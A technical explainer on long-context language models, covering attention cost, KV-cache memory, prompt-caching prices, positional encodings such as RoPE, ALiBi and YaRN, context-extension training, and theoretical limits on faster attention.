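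The maximum length then grows in proportion to the number of devices. With eight A100s, Liu and colleagues raised the longest sequence on which they could train a 7-billion-parameter model from 32,000 tokens to 256,000. They described the method as "essentially achieving near-infinite context size".

That describes the memory problem fairly, since adding devices always makes room for more text, but it is misleading about the total computation. If the text and the number of devices both grow tenfold, attention work grows a hundredfold, so each device has ten times as much to do and the wait is ten times as long. At Meta's measured speed, Llama 3.1 405B would need 77 seconds for a million tokens on 128 GPUs, 11 minutes for 10 million on 1,280, and nearly two and a half hours for 133 million on 17,000.

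Adding devices also does not reduce the total work. Yang and colleagues, who adapted Ring Attention for their system, cut the prefill time for 128,000 tokens from 42 seconds on 8 GPUs to 3.8 seconds on 128. That is 11 times faster with 16 times the hardware, so total GPU time rose by almost half.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 13 billion parameters on long texts. Their method allowed sequences of millions of tokens, but they stopped at 512,000 because of their cloud computing budget. They also calculated how sequence length affects the computation needed to train on a fixed amount of text. For a model the size of GPT-3, going from sequences of about 4,000 tokens to more than 10 million takes 163 times as much computation.

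*Medha*, a system for serving long contexts, nevertheless scales exact attention beyond 10 million tokens, again by spreading the work over many devices. A provider that advertises such a length may therefore be paying for enough devices to run exact attention, rather than using a new kind of attention.

### Smaller keys and values

Designers can also shrink the cache by having query heads share keys and values. Llama 3.1 405B uses grouped-query attention, in which each group of 16 query heads shares one set, so its 128 query heads need only 8 key-value heads.

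DeepSeek V3, a large open model from China, goes further by storing a single compressed vector of 512 numbers, plus 64 numbers for position, for each token and layer. Each head derives its own keys and values from the compressed vector. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of the limits on inference speed, gives these dimensions and the model's layer count of 61. At 2 bytes per number, the cache takes 61 × 576 × 2 = 70,272 bytes per token.

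Another option is to store each number less precisely. According to Yang and colleagues, formats of 3 to 8 bits reduce memory use by a factor of two to four.

| Design | Cache per token | Cache for 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, if every query head had its own keys and values | 8.3 MB | 8.3 TB |
| Llama 3.1 405B as built, 16 bits | 516 KB | 516 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B as built, 4 bits | 129 KB | 129 GB |
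| DeepSeek V3, 16 bits | 70 KB | 70 GB |

The first and last rows differ by a factor of more than a hundred, and without a saving of about that size, a window of a million tokens would hardly be a commercial product. Even so, all four caches double in size when the text doubles in length.

Sharing keys again leaves the number of operations about the same, because each of the 128 query heads still compares every token with every earlier one. The number of key-value heads therefore appears in the formula for the cache but not in the formula for attention work. To reduce the number of comparisons, a model has to skip some tokens or summarize them, as sparse, windowed and linear attention do.

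Small models also need a lot of memory to process long texts. Alibaba's Qwen team recommended at least 120 GB of GPU memory to run its Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M model on a million tokens, as the programmer Simon Willison noted on his weblog in January 2025. The model's 7 billion parameters take up only about 14 GB of that when stored at 16 bits each.

### The cost of each output token

After prefill, each new token of the answer has a single query, which the model matches with all n stored keys, so the work per output token is about

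$$2N+4Ldn$$

With a million tokens of context, Llama 3.1 405B needs 9 × 10¹² operations to produce one token, less than a 500,000th of the operations in the prefill. The amount of data to read now matters more than the arithmetic, because the GPUs have to read all the parameters and the whole cache from main memory to produce that token.

At moderate lengths, the parameters make up most of that data, and the length of the context hardly matters. When Yang and colleagues lengthened the context from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens on one machine, the time per output token rose only from 44.5 to 46.3 milliseconds. At the longer length, an answer of 1,000 tokens would take about 46 seconds, slightly more than the prefill. At a million tokens, the cache is larger than the parameters. It takes up 516 GB at 16 bits per value, while the parameters take up about 405 GB at 8 bits each. Joining four machines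 in a ring slowed generation to 71 milliseconds per output token, because communication added more time than was saved on attention.

Memory also determines how many users a machine can serve. The eight GPUs in Meta's machine have 768 GB in total. With the parameters loaded, at most 363 GB is left for caches, which is enough for 70 users with 10,000 tokens each or for one user with 700,000. The GPUs can work on many answers at once, so each reading of the parameters serves all 70 users, but each user's text needs its own cache. A long context is therefore expensive for the provider even when the reply is short.

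### Caching between requests

A language model retains no state between requests unless the provider stores it, so someone who asks twenty questions about the same archive would normally pay to prefill it twenty times. With prompt caching, the provider keeps the KV cache after the first request and prefills only the new tokens for the next.

Yang and colleagues measured the effect of caching on 32 GPUs with a total context of 128,000 tokens. The first output token took 11.5 seconds when the whole context was new and 0.9 seconds when 99% of it was already in the cache. By the formulas, the computation fell about 70-fold, but the wait fell only 13-fold, so part of the wait does not depend on how many tokens are new.

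A cache can be reused only up to the first change in the text. From the second layer onwards, a token's key and value depend on the tokens before it, so correcting a word on page 1 invalidates the stored entries for every later page. It is therefore better to put the documents first and the question last, so that the documents' entries can be reused when the question changes.

### What users pay

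Providers have often passed the extra cost of long prompts on to customers as a surcharge. In May 2024, Google charged $3.50 per million input tokens for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and $7 for prompts of more than 128,000 tokens. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the price doubled from $1.25 to $2.50 above 200,000 tokens, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still had a surcharge above the same threshold in March 2026, according to Willison. Anthropic introduced a surcharge in August 2025, when it extended Claude Sonnet 4 to a million tokens. For prompts of more than 200,000 tokens, it charged $6 per million input tokens instead of $3, and $22.50 per million output tokens instead of $15.

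Anthropic has since dropped the surcharge. Its *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* announced in March 2026 that a request of 900,000 tokens would cost the same per token as one of 9,000, and its price list extends this to later models. OpenAI still has a surcharge. GPT-6 Astra has the same threshold as GPT-6.2 Astra, 272,000 input tokens. Above it, the input price doubles and the output price rises by half for the full request. A prompt of 272,000 tokens thus costs $2.72, and one of 273,000 costs $5.46.

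| Price per million tokens | Input | Cached input | Output | Reading 900,000 new tokens once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, any length | $8 | $0.20 | $40 | $7.20 |
| GPT-6 Astra, up to 272,000 input tokens | $10 | $1 | $50 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, above 272,000 | $20 | $2 | $75 | $18.00 |

The Claude prices come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

A price doubling at around 200,000 tokens is roughly what the worked example would suggest. For Llama 3.1 405B, the average work per input token in a prompt of 196,000 tokens is twice that in a very short prompt. This may be a coincidence, since Google, OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the dimensions of their models. In the same Llama model, a token in a prompt of 900,000 takes about 5.3 times as much prefill work as one in a prompt of 9,000, yet Anthropic charges the same price per token at both lengths. Anthropic's newer models may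 use attention that needs much less compute, revenue from the many short requests may cover the cost of the few long ones, or the company may accept a lower margin on long prompts to attract customers. A flat price is therefore weak evidence that the cost has become flat.

Prices for cached text follow the underlying costs more visibly. When Google introduced caching for Gemini in 2024, it halved the price of the repeated text but charged $4.50 per million tokens for every hour of storage, in effect charging for the memory that the cache occupied. Anthropic instead charges more for the first reading. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, that reading costs 1.25 times the normal input price if the cache lasts five minutes and twice the normal price if it lasts an hour. Reading the text again usually costs a tenth of the normal price. Anthropic cut that by a further 75% for its top models in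 September 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

For a user with a large archive, this matters more than the surcharge. Without caching, asking Claude Fable 5.2 twenty questions about the same 900,000 tokens would cost $144, not counting the questions and answers. With caching, if the user asks them all within an hour and the usual storage rate applies, the first costs $14.40 and each of the others 18 cents, for a total of about $18.

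## Checking how positions are encoded and how long the training texts were

The attention formula ignores word order. If we swap "rain" and "fell" in the example "Rain fell. It", the keys still get the same scores and the output for "it" is still (7.14, 1.39). Information about order and distance has to come from the positional encoding, which the model learns to interpret from its training texts. A text longer than any of the training texts contains positions and distances that the model was never trained on. Many models fail on such texts, long before dilution or computing requirements would stop them.

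### The hope of 2017 and its test

Vaswani and colleagues hoped their position encoding would extrapolate to texts longer than those seen in training. It adds sine and cosine values to each token's vector, some changing quickly from one position to the next and others slowly. These functions have a value at every position, however long the text is.

Press, Smith and Lewis (2021) tested that hope in *Train Short, Test Long*. They trained small language models on 512-token stretches of Wikipedia, changing only the positional encoding, and measured perplexity, a model's uncertainty about the next token, on longer stretches. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

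| Perplexity at a length of | 512 | 1,012 | 2,512 | 15,512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine waves (2017) | 20.1 | 43.5 | 132 | 406 |
| Rotary encoding | 20.1 | 21.4 | 31.6 | 79.3 |
| ALiBi | 19.7 | 18.7 | 18.4 | 18.3 |

The model with sine-wave position encoding worked on texts up to about 50 tokens longer than those it was trained on, then got steadily worse. At twice the training length, its perplexity had more than doubled. The models were otherwise the same, so the encoding caused the decline.

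### ALiBi and its soft window

The last row of the table belongs to the encoding that Press and colleagues proposed, Attention with Linear Biases (ALiBi). It adds nothing to the token vectors. Instead, it subtracts a penalty from each match score in proportion to the distance Δ between the two tokens:

$$\text{score}=q\cdot k-m\Delta$$

The slope m is fixed before training and differs between heads. In a model with eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256.

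After softmax, the penalty multiplies the token's weight by e^(−mΔ). In the steepest head, a token 20 places back has its score reduced by 10, which divides its weight by about 22,000. In the flattest head, the same reduction occurs 2,560 places back. If all tokens matched the query equally well, the flattest head would give 98% of its weight to the latest 1,024 tokens, however long the text was.

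So ALiBi works like a window with a soft edge. Its perplexity stays low because the tokens that carry nearly all the weight are always at distances seen in training, and it prevents dilution because the distant tokens' combined weight stays small. But to get as much weight as a nearby token, a token 10,000 places back needs a score 39 points higher before the distance penalty, even in the head where that penalty is smallest. The widest spread of scores that Veličković and colleagues found in a Gemma model, which doesn't use ALiBi, was 32.7.

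Press and colleagues found signs of this limit themselves. In their main test, they cut the text into separate pieces, so the first few tokens of each piece had almost no context. Longer pieces mean fewer such beginnings, which lowers perplexity even if the model never looks further back. Longer inputs no longer helped when they instead moved the window along one token at a time, which gave every prediction a full window of context. The model trained on 512 tokens had a perplexity of 17.98 at that length and 18.30 at 3,072. They concluded that ALiBi might not be using any context beyond its training length. ALiBi lets a model run on long texts without breaking down, but it does little to help a user who needs a fact from the first page.

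### Rotary encoding

Most open models now use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which dates from 2021. It groups the entries of each query and key into pairs and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. The model turns every arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. With d_k entries in a key, pair j turns by

$$\theta_j=b^{-2j/d_k}$$

radians per token, where j runs from 0 to d_k/2 − 1 and the base b is traditionally 10,000. When a query at position m meets a key at position n, only the difference between their turns affects the score. Leaving out the usual scaling, the score is

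$$\text{score}(m-n)=\sum_j A_j\cos\big((m-n)\,\theta_j+\varphi_j\big)$$

Here A_j is the product of the two arrows' lengths, and φ_j is the angle between them before they are turned. Both depend on the tokens' content, and position matters only through the distance m − n.

Pair j completes a full turn every 2π/θ_j tokens. For a head size of 128 and a base of 10,000, this gives:

| Pair | Tokens per full turn | Turns within 4,096 tokens |
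|---|---|---|
| 0 (fastest) | 6.3 | 652 |
| 32 | 628 | 6.5 |
| 45 | 4,080 | 1.0 |
| 63 (slowest) | 54,400 | 0.075 |

In a model trained on texts of 4,096 tokens, the slowest pair therefore makes less than 8% of a turn during training, reaching angles of up to 27°. In a text of 8,192 tokens, that pair reaches 54°. The fast pairs went through every angle hundreds of times in training, so longer texts give them no new angles. But 18 of the 64 pairs never completed a turn. *HiRoPE* (2024) uses the same criterion for code models and counts only 63% to 70% of the encoding as reliable beyond the training length.

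Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, showed that unfamiliar angles can produce extreme attention scores. They fitted curves of the form above to random scores, roughly between −1 and 1, at distances of up to 2,048. Nearly all the curves stayed moderate within that range, but beyond it they could exceed 8,000. A single score that large takes all the weight in a softmax. On a set of books, the perplexity of Meta's LLaMA 7B, trained on 2,048 tokens, rose from 7.2 at that length to over 1,000 at 4,096, about as bad as an untrained network. Exceeding the training length can therefore ruin a model's use of the whole text, including the part nearby. At position 3,000, such a model can't answer a question even if the answer is at position 2,900.

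### Stretching the rotations

Chen and colleagues' remedy, position interpolation, shrinks positions to fit the range used in training. To run a 2,048-token model on 32,768 tokens, it divides every position by 16, so position 32,000 becomes 2,000 and position 32,001 becomes 2,000.06. The model wasn't trained on fractional positions, but they lie between positions it was trained on, and the cosine curves are smooth there.

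After 1,000 steps of further training with interpolation, LLaMA 7B had a perplexity of 7.23 at 2,048 tokens and 6.77 at 32,768. Without interpolation, more than 10,000 steps raised the usable length only from 2,048 to 2,560 tokens.

The drawback is that neighbouring tokens become harder to tell apart. The fastest pair normally turns 57° from one token to the next, but only 3.6° after the division by 16. *YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by treating pairs differently according to how many turns each makes within the training length. For the Llama models, it leaves pairs with more than 32 turns unchanged, fully stretches those with less than one turn, and partly stretches the rest. In the example above, these groups contain 21, 18 and 25 pairs respectively. YaRN also counteracts dilution by multiplying all scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the stretch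 and is about 1.8 for a 32-fold stretch.

Peng and colleagues extended Llama 2's context from 4,096 tokens to 64,000 with 400 training steps, or about 1.7 billion tokens. They then doubled the target length to 128,000 tokens and trained for another 200 steps, still on pieces of 64,000 tokens. The 7-billion-parameter model's perplexity kept falling up to 128,000 tokens, where it reached 2.37, although the model had not been trained on texts that long. This is some evidence that a model can work beyond its training length, but the test used only ten documents and measured only perplexity.

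Perplexity can be misleading because nearby text is enough to predict most tokens. Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, applied YaRN without further training and tested the model at up to twice its training length. Perplexity stayed flat, but the model couldn't find a fact placed far from the question. The model did about as well as one given only the end of the text, cut to the training length. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) also found low perplexity with failed retrieval when the base b was too small for the text length.

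Gelberg and colleagues argue that any method of this kind must slow the slow pairs further, by at least the factor by which the text has grown, to keep their angles within the range seen in training. Heads that attend to a particular position, such as the previous token, rely mainly on fast pairs and are barely affected. But heads that match content rely on the slow pairs, and the change shifts their weights most at long distances. Further training can repair this, so the argument applies to a provider that changes a setting and advertises a longer window without further training, but not to YaRN as Peng and colleagues used it.

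Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspect in *LongRoPE2* that even the middle pairs were trained too little. In Microsoft's Phi3-mini, trained on texts of 2,048 tokens, the slowest pair completes less than 4% of a turn over that length, and in theory the stretching should start at pair 31 of 48. Shang and colleagues instead searched for the stretch that best predicted tokens that depend on information from far back, which placed the boundary at pair 25. They then trained the model simultaneously on short texts with the original rotations and long texts with the stretched rotations. The finished model switches between the two sets of rotations according to input length.

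The switch also addresses the harm that stretching does to performance on short texts. Extending Phi3-mini to 128,000 tokens with YaRN lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 7.6 points. With the new method, Llama 3 8B kept over 98.5% of its performance on short texts. It also reached an effective length of 128,000 tokens on RULER, a set of 13 synthetic long-text tasks, after training on only 10 billion tokens. The survey *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) warns against assuming that other models would do as well.

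### Removing the encoding

If unfamiliar positions cause the failure, one possible remedy is to remove the positional encoding. A model without it (NoPE) can still learn about order, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The first token attends to one token and the hundredth to a hundred, which is enough for the first layer to work out positions. However, such models train more slowly and end up with higher perplexity. They also don't fully avoid the problem because, according to *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024), they develop their own position signals, which become unfamiliar beyond the training length too.

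Gelberg and colleagues combine the two approaches in a method called DroPE. They train a model with RoPE, remove it near the end of training, and then continue training briefly at the original length. In one experiment, models with half a billion parameters had to find facts in texts twice as long as those in training. In one task they had to find several facts by name, and in another a single named fact among others.

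| Correct answers at twice the training length | Several facts | One fact among others |
|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 0% | 0% |
| RoPE with YaRN, no further training | 17.8% | 0.5% |
| ALiBi | 5.2% | 0% |
| NoPE | 9.2% | 36.2% |
| DroPE | 28.0% | 41.6% |

DroPE did best, but it missed more than half the facts at only twice the length. On Llama 2 7B, it averaged 26.1 on three long-document tasks, compared with 21.9 for the best stretching method, again without training on longer texts. These results suggest that removing the encoding helps, but they are little evidence that windows dozens of times longer than the training texts would work.

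### Long distances are rare in training

A model can also be short of practice within its training length. In a text of T tokens, two tokens that are i places apart occur T − i times. Neighbours occur T − 1 times, but only one pair spans the whole text. The share of token pairs that are at least a fraction x of the text apart is therefore about

$$(1-x)^2$$

Only a quarter of all pairs are at least T/2 apart, and only a sixteenth at least 3T/4.

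Real training data is skewed even further toward short distances between tokens because many documents are shorter than the maximum length. An, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?*, counted these distances in SlimPajama, a widely used collection of training texts, with a training length of 2,048 tokens. Less than 20% of token pairs were at least 1,024 tokens apart, and less than 5% were at least 1,536 apart.

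To see whether this matters, they trained two models with 1.3 billion parameters from scratch, one on sequences of about 2,000 tokens and the other on 4,000. They defined effective length as the longest text in which a model could find at least two of four hidden six-digit numbers. The 4,000-token model reached an effective length of 1,400 tokens after 400 billion tokens of training, while the 2,000-token model needed about a trillion. But both reached 1,280 after that distance had occurred about 100 billion times in their training. So how often a distance occurs seems to matter more than the nominal training length. Two small models are weak evidence for a general rule, but the finding fits the failures of larger models. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, was trained on texts of up to 128,000 tokens but got much worse at finding facts more than 90,000 tokens back.

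STRING, the remedy that An and colleagues propose, relabels the longest distances as shorter ones that the model is well trained on, without changing any weights. In a text of nine tokens, the distances from the last token to each token, including itself, would normally be 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. STRING changes these to 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 2, 1 and 0, then adds a small constant to the first six so that the true neighbours remain the closest. In a 128,000-token model with the recommended settings, a token 100,000 places back is labelled as about 57,000 places back.

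| Score with 128,000 tokens | Original | With STRING |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, finding four hidden numbers | 66.0 | 95.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RULER | 77.0 | 80.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, RULER | 66.6 | 81.7 |
| Qwen2 72B, RULER | 53.7 | 84.6 |

This is good evidence for An and colleagues' explanation. The models could evidently use distant text once it had a familiar position label, so memory and dilution cannot have been the main obstacles in these tests. But the gain for Qwen2 overstates the effect of rare distances. *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (2024) reports that Qwen2 was trained on 32,000-token texts and that its window was stretched to 128,000 tokens with YaRN. Many of the distances were therefore entirely new to it, not just rare. On RULER's aggregation tasks, which require combining information from the whole text, the benefit depended on the model.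 Llama 3.1 8B improved only from 36.2 to 37.6, but Llama 3.1 70B rose from 39.8 to 50.0 and Qwen2 72B from 70.3 to 83.7.

### How developers extend the window

Developers train models almost entirely on short texts, because attention takes much more computation on long ones. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes training on more than 35 trillion tokens in sequences of 4,096 tokens, then on hundreds of billions in sequences of 32,768. In the second of these stages, three quarters of the texts had more than 16,384 tokens.

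For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta raised the context length from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens in six stages, using about 800 billion training tokens in total. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta moved to the next length only when the model had fully recovered its performance on short texts and could find a hidden fact anywhere in texts of the current length. The second condition is easy to meet, and An and colleagues report that the 70-billion-parameter version has an effective length of 64,000 tokens on RULER, half its training length.

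Alibaba's Qwen team also trained in stages to build a model with a million-token window. *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report* (2025) lists five stages, the first two at 4,096 and 32,768 tokens. Training in stages takes less compute than training at the full length from the start of the extension, and it may also work better. In *Bootstrap Your Own Context Length* (2024), a model extended directly to a million tokens did slightly worse than one extended gradually.

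The open model Solar Open 2 shows how much training data a developer may now use to extend the context window. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists 10 trillion tokens for general training, another trillion for higher-quality text, and 0.9 trillion for a final stage that extends the window to a million tokens. That stage, which also adds examples of reasoning and of work as an agent, accounts for about 8% of the total.

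Developers usually raise the base b as well, which slows the rotations. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes raising it to 8 million and using YaRN to extend the context from 4,096 to 64,000 tokens. With a head size of 128, the slowest rotation would then take about 39 million tokens to complete a full turn, up from 54,400. A second stage of training then restored skills in mathematics, code and reasoning that the first stage could weaken.

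Long training texts are hard to find. A novel the length of *The Great Gatsby* fills only 7% of a million-token training example. *LongRoPE* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which describes a window of more than 2 million tokens, gives this scarcity as one reason windows had been limited to around 128,000. *Scaling Instruction-Tuned LLMs to Million-Token Contexts via Hierarchical Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) joined up to twelve documents to make one example. It used 2,000 examples of 180,000 tokens, but only 200 of a million.

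Joining unrelated documents makes a training text longer but does little to teach the model to use distant passages, because the words in one document rarely help to predict those in another. Developers therefore write questions whose answers depend on distant passages. For *Apertus 1.5* (2026), they inserted questions with checkable answers, along with those answers, into long documents. Most of the 50 to 63 billion tokens in each extension step still came from the ordinary training mixture, which helps to preserve the model's other skills. In *TuringLLM* (2026), synthetic tasks make up 20% of the long-text training data. They include needle tests, in which the model must find one fact hidden in a long text, so a good score on a needle test may partly reflect practice on that kind of test.

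A model may use long contexts poorly even if it was trained at their full length. *Think Twice* (2026), a report on the Metis-1.6 models, describes 18 billion tokens of extra training on sequences of up to 163,840 tokens. The larger model's perplexity at the end of long documents fell from about 296 to 4.5. Its success rate at finding a hidden fact at 131,072 tokens rose from 20% to 69% after 12 billion tokens of this training, then fell to 67% by the end. On RULER, it scored 84% at 4,000 tokens and 60% at 128,000.

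### Llama 4 Scout

Meta released Llama 4 Scout in April 2025 with an advertised window of 10 million tokens, then by far the longest of any well-known open model. According to Meta's announcement, the training length was 256,000 tokens. Other models have had windows longer than their training texts, but by a much smaller factor. *Thus Spake Long-Context Large Language Model* (2025) gives the figures for MiniMax-Text-01.

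| Model | Training length | Window | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 128,000 | 128,000 | 1 |
| Qwen2 72B | 32,000 | 128,000 | 4 |
| MiniMax-Text-01 | 1 million | 4 million | 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 256,000 | 10 million | 39 |

By the formula for distances, about 95% of the token pairs in a 10-million-token text are further apart than any pair Scout was trained on. Meta designed the model with this in mind. Some of its layers have no positional encoding, so they avoid rotations not covered in training, and the model rescales attention scores on long inputs to counter dilution. Both ideas are reasonable, but the experiments with NoPE and DroPE show how much retrieval can suffer at only twice the training length.

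Meta supported the 10-million figure with needle tests and with measurements of how well the model predicts the next token in long stretches of code. The YaRN experiments showed that a model can predict well while ignoring everything far back in the text. The needle tests are better evidence, but they show only that the model can find a conspicuous fact.

Scout did poorly in independent testing at much shorter lengths. Fiction.LiveBench, a test by the story-writing site Fiction.live, consists of questions about long stories, and answering them requires some inference. In the first results after the release, Scout answered about 16% correctly at 120,000 tokens, compared with about 90% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta acknowledged at the time that the quality of the Llama 4 models varied between the services running them, so faulty set-ups may have lowered Scout's score.

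Unfamiliar positions cannot explain that result, because 120,000 tokens is less than half of Scout's training length. The rarity of long distances between tokens in training may have contributed, or Scout may be generally weak at this kind of question. Either way, because Scout does poorly with a 120,000-token story, there is little reason to trust it with a text 80 times as long. The 10 million tokens are best understood as the length of input Scout accepts.

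## Checking whether lower cost comes from reading less of the text

At 10 million tokens, dense attention accounts for nearly all of a model's computation, so a provider offering that length has a strong reason to avoid comparing each token with every earlier one. Mathematical theory gives a fairly clear answer on whether a model can do this without losing anything.

### What theory allows

Attention takes in n queries, n keys and n values and returns n outputs. The n² match scores are only an intermediate step, so a cleverer method might reach the same outputs without computing all of them. *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde, 2022) gave the first proof that this is unlikely. The proof assumes the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), a conjecture about k-SAT, the problem of deciding whether N yes-or-no variables can be set to meet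 every condition in a list, where each condition involves at most k variables. Trying every assignment takes 2^N steps, and SETH is the conjecture that no algorithm does much better when k is large. More precisely, for every ε > 0, there is a k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in 2^((1−ε)N) steps. SETH is stronger than P ≠ NP, and nobody has proved or refuted it in over 20 years.

The link to attention is a search for pairs. Splitting the variables into two halves gives 2^(N/2) partial assignments for each half. Each partial assignment becomes a vector with one entry per condition, which is 0 if the assignment already meets the condition and 1 if it doesn't. Two partial assignments together solve the puzzle exactly when, for every condition, at least one of their vectors has a 0, so that their dot product is zero. With 40 variables, each list has about a million vectors, and there are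 about a trillion pairs. A method that found such a pair in two lists of n vectors in n^(2−ε) steps would solve the puzzle in 2^((1−ε/2)N) steps, so SETH would be false.

Fast attention would be such a method. Duman Keles and colleagues first convert the problem so that the wanted pair has a high dot product, at least t, instead of zero. They then use one list as queries and the other as keys, and multiply all scores by a factor C. In the simplest version of the proof, which leaves out softmax's division by the total, no output can exceed n·e^(C(t−1)) if there is no such pair, but some output is at least e^(Ct) if there is one. The two cases can be told apart once C exceeds ln n. A single token needs essentially the same gap in score to stand out among n others.

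*Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* (Alman and Song, 2023) showed that the size of the scores determines whether attention can be approximated both quickly and accurately. The result covers heads whose dimension grows in proportion to log n. If the largest possible score grows more slowly than log n, the paper's algorithm approximates attention very accurately in time almost proportional to n. If that score grows as fast as log n, no method can be both this accurate and substantially faster than n², assuming SETH. However, scores small enough for the fast algorithm are also too small to give any one token a useful share of the weight in a long text.

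It's not obvious which side real models fall on. *Support Basis*, by Aliakbarpour, Braverman and colleagues, reports that the assumption of small entries in the queries and keys rarely holds in practice. *Approaching I/O-optimality for Approximate Attention* (2026) points out that the size of these entries may not grow with context length at all. In that case a long enough text would fall on the easy side, but only because of dilution. Head size also matters. *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (2026) notes that classical numerical methods compute similar sums in near-linear time when the number of dimensions is fixed. But their running time rises steeply with that number, and a typical head has 128 dimensions.

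These early results ruled out only extremely accurate approximations, and a language model can tolerate cruder ones. *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* (Haverbeck, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) extends the results to crude approximations. If all values lie between 0 and 1, a program that always answers 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5. The paper proves that, under SETH, no substantially subquadratic method can guarantee a smaller error on all inputs. Processing the KV cache in advance doesn't help. A fast method also can't guarantee finding the important tokens, even when one token is known to hold a large share of the weight.

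The theorem concerns guarantees for every possible input, so a method may still work well on ordinary text, which is far from a worst case. It also concerns how computation grows with length, so a method could still use 20 times less computation at every length. A company can therefore advertise faster-than-quadratic attention, as the maker of SubQ does, without contradicting the theorem, but any such method must fail on some inputs. How a method that uses less computation falls short depends on whether it restricts attention to certain places, approximates the average, or selects a few tokens for each query.

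### Sliding windows

In a sliding window, each token attends only to the latest w tokens, so the total work grows in proportion to the length of the text and the cache stops growing at w tokens. Information from further back can still reach a token, because each layer after the first reads tokens that already contain information from their own windows. After l layers, it can come from up to l × w tokens back, or about 131,000 for 32 layers and a window of 4,096. But each layer averages it with information from other tokens, so it can be lost along the way, much as in a recurrent network.

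Models trained with dense attention predict text badly when they are limited to a window of the most recent tokens. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) reports that Llama 2 13B had a perplexity of 5,158 on a book of 65,000 tokens with a window of 1,024. Keeping the first four tokens along with the latest 1,020 lowered the perplexity to 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their content hardly matters.

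Xiao and colleagues explain that softmax weights must sum to one even when nothing matches the query. The model learns to put the excess weight on the first few tokens, which every later token can attend to. They call these tokens attention sinks. If the sinks hold 90% of a head's weight, removing them multiplies every other weight by ten, and later layers receive vectors unlike those in training.

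StreamingLLM keeps four attention sinks and a window of recent tokens. It numbers tokens by their position in the cache rather than in the text, so positions stay within the range the model was trained on. Perplexity stayed stable over 4 million tokens of concatenated books, and generation was up to 22 times faster than recomputing the window for every new token.

Xiao and colleagues describe StreamingLLM as handling text of infinite length, but they also state that it does not extend the context length. With a cache of 2,048 tokens, the model can access only 0.05% of a 4-million-token text at a time. As with ALiBi, losing access to the rest barely affects perplexity. They also tested question answering on inputs of up to about 120,000 tokens, but they always placed the answer 20 lines before the question. StreamingLLM suits a chatbot that has to run for days without crashing, but it cannot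 help someone who asks about page 1 of an archive after the model has read page 300.

### Compressed memory

A model can add all its old tokens to a fixed-size store instead of discarding them. In *Leave No Context Behind*, Munkhdalai, Faruqui and Gopal (2024) at Google proposed such a method, Infini-attention, which they said scales language models to "infinitely long inputs".

The store is a matrix M and a vector z. For every token, the model applies a function φ to the key, multiplies the result by the value, and adds the product to M. It also adds φ(k) to z. To look something up, it computes

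$$\text{output}=\frac{\varphi(q)\,M}{\varphi(q)\cdot z},\qquad M=\sum_i \varphi(k_i)^{T}v_i,\qquad z=\sum_i\varphi(k_i)$$

The function φ adds 1 to each positive entry x and replaces every other entry with e^x, so the results are always positive. In the example "Rain fell. It", the query (2, 0) becomes (3, 1), and the keys for "rain", "fell" and "it" become (2, 1), (1, 2) and (1.5, 1.5). The sums are

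$$M=\begin{pmatrix}23&13\\13&23\end{pmatrix},\qquad z=(4.5,\;4.5)$$

and the output is (82, 62) ÷ 18 = (4.56, 3.44). M would still have four entries after a million tokens, which is where the saving comes from.

| Weight of | rain | fell | it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 |
| Fixed-size memory | 0.389 | 0.278 | 0.333 |

The second row shows the weights implied by the memory's output, which are never calculated directly. They are much flatter than the softmax weights, and a larger query sharpens them only slightly. If the query doubles to (4, 0), softmax gives "rain" 55 times the weight of "fell", while the memory gives it 1.6 times. However much larger that query gets, the memory's ratio stays below 2.

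Infini-attention uses this memory only for older text. It reads in segments of 2,048 tokens, applies ordinary attention within each segment, then adds the segment's keys and values to the memory. Each head has a learned gate that mixes the output of ordinary attention with what it retrieves from the memory. In a variant, the model first looks up the value the memory returns for a key and adds only the difference between the new value and that one, so that repeated information doesn't pile up.

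The small models that Munkhdalai and colleagues tested had 12 layers of 8 heads with a head size of 128, so Infini-attention's memory takes 12 × 8 × 128 × 129, or about 1.6 million, numbers. An earlier design, the Memorizing Transformer, needs 114 times as many to store the keys and values of 65,000 tokens. Infini-attention nevertheless had the lower perplexity on a collection of books, 9.65 against 11.37. They also report that a model with 1 billion parameters passed a needle test at a million tokens, and that one with 8 billion set a record for summarizing books of up to 500,000 tokens.

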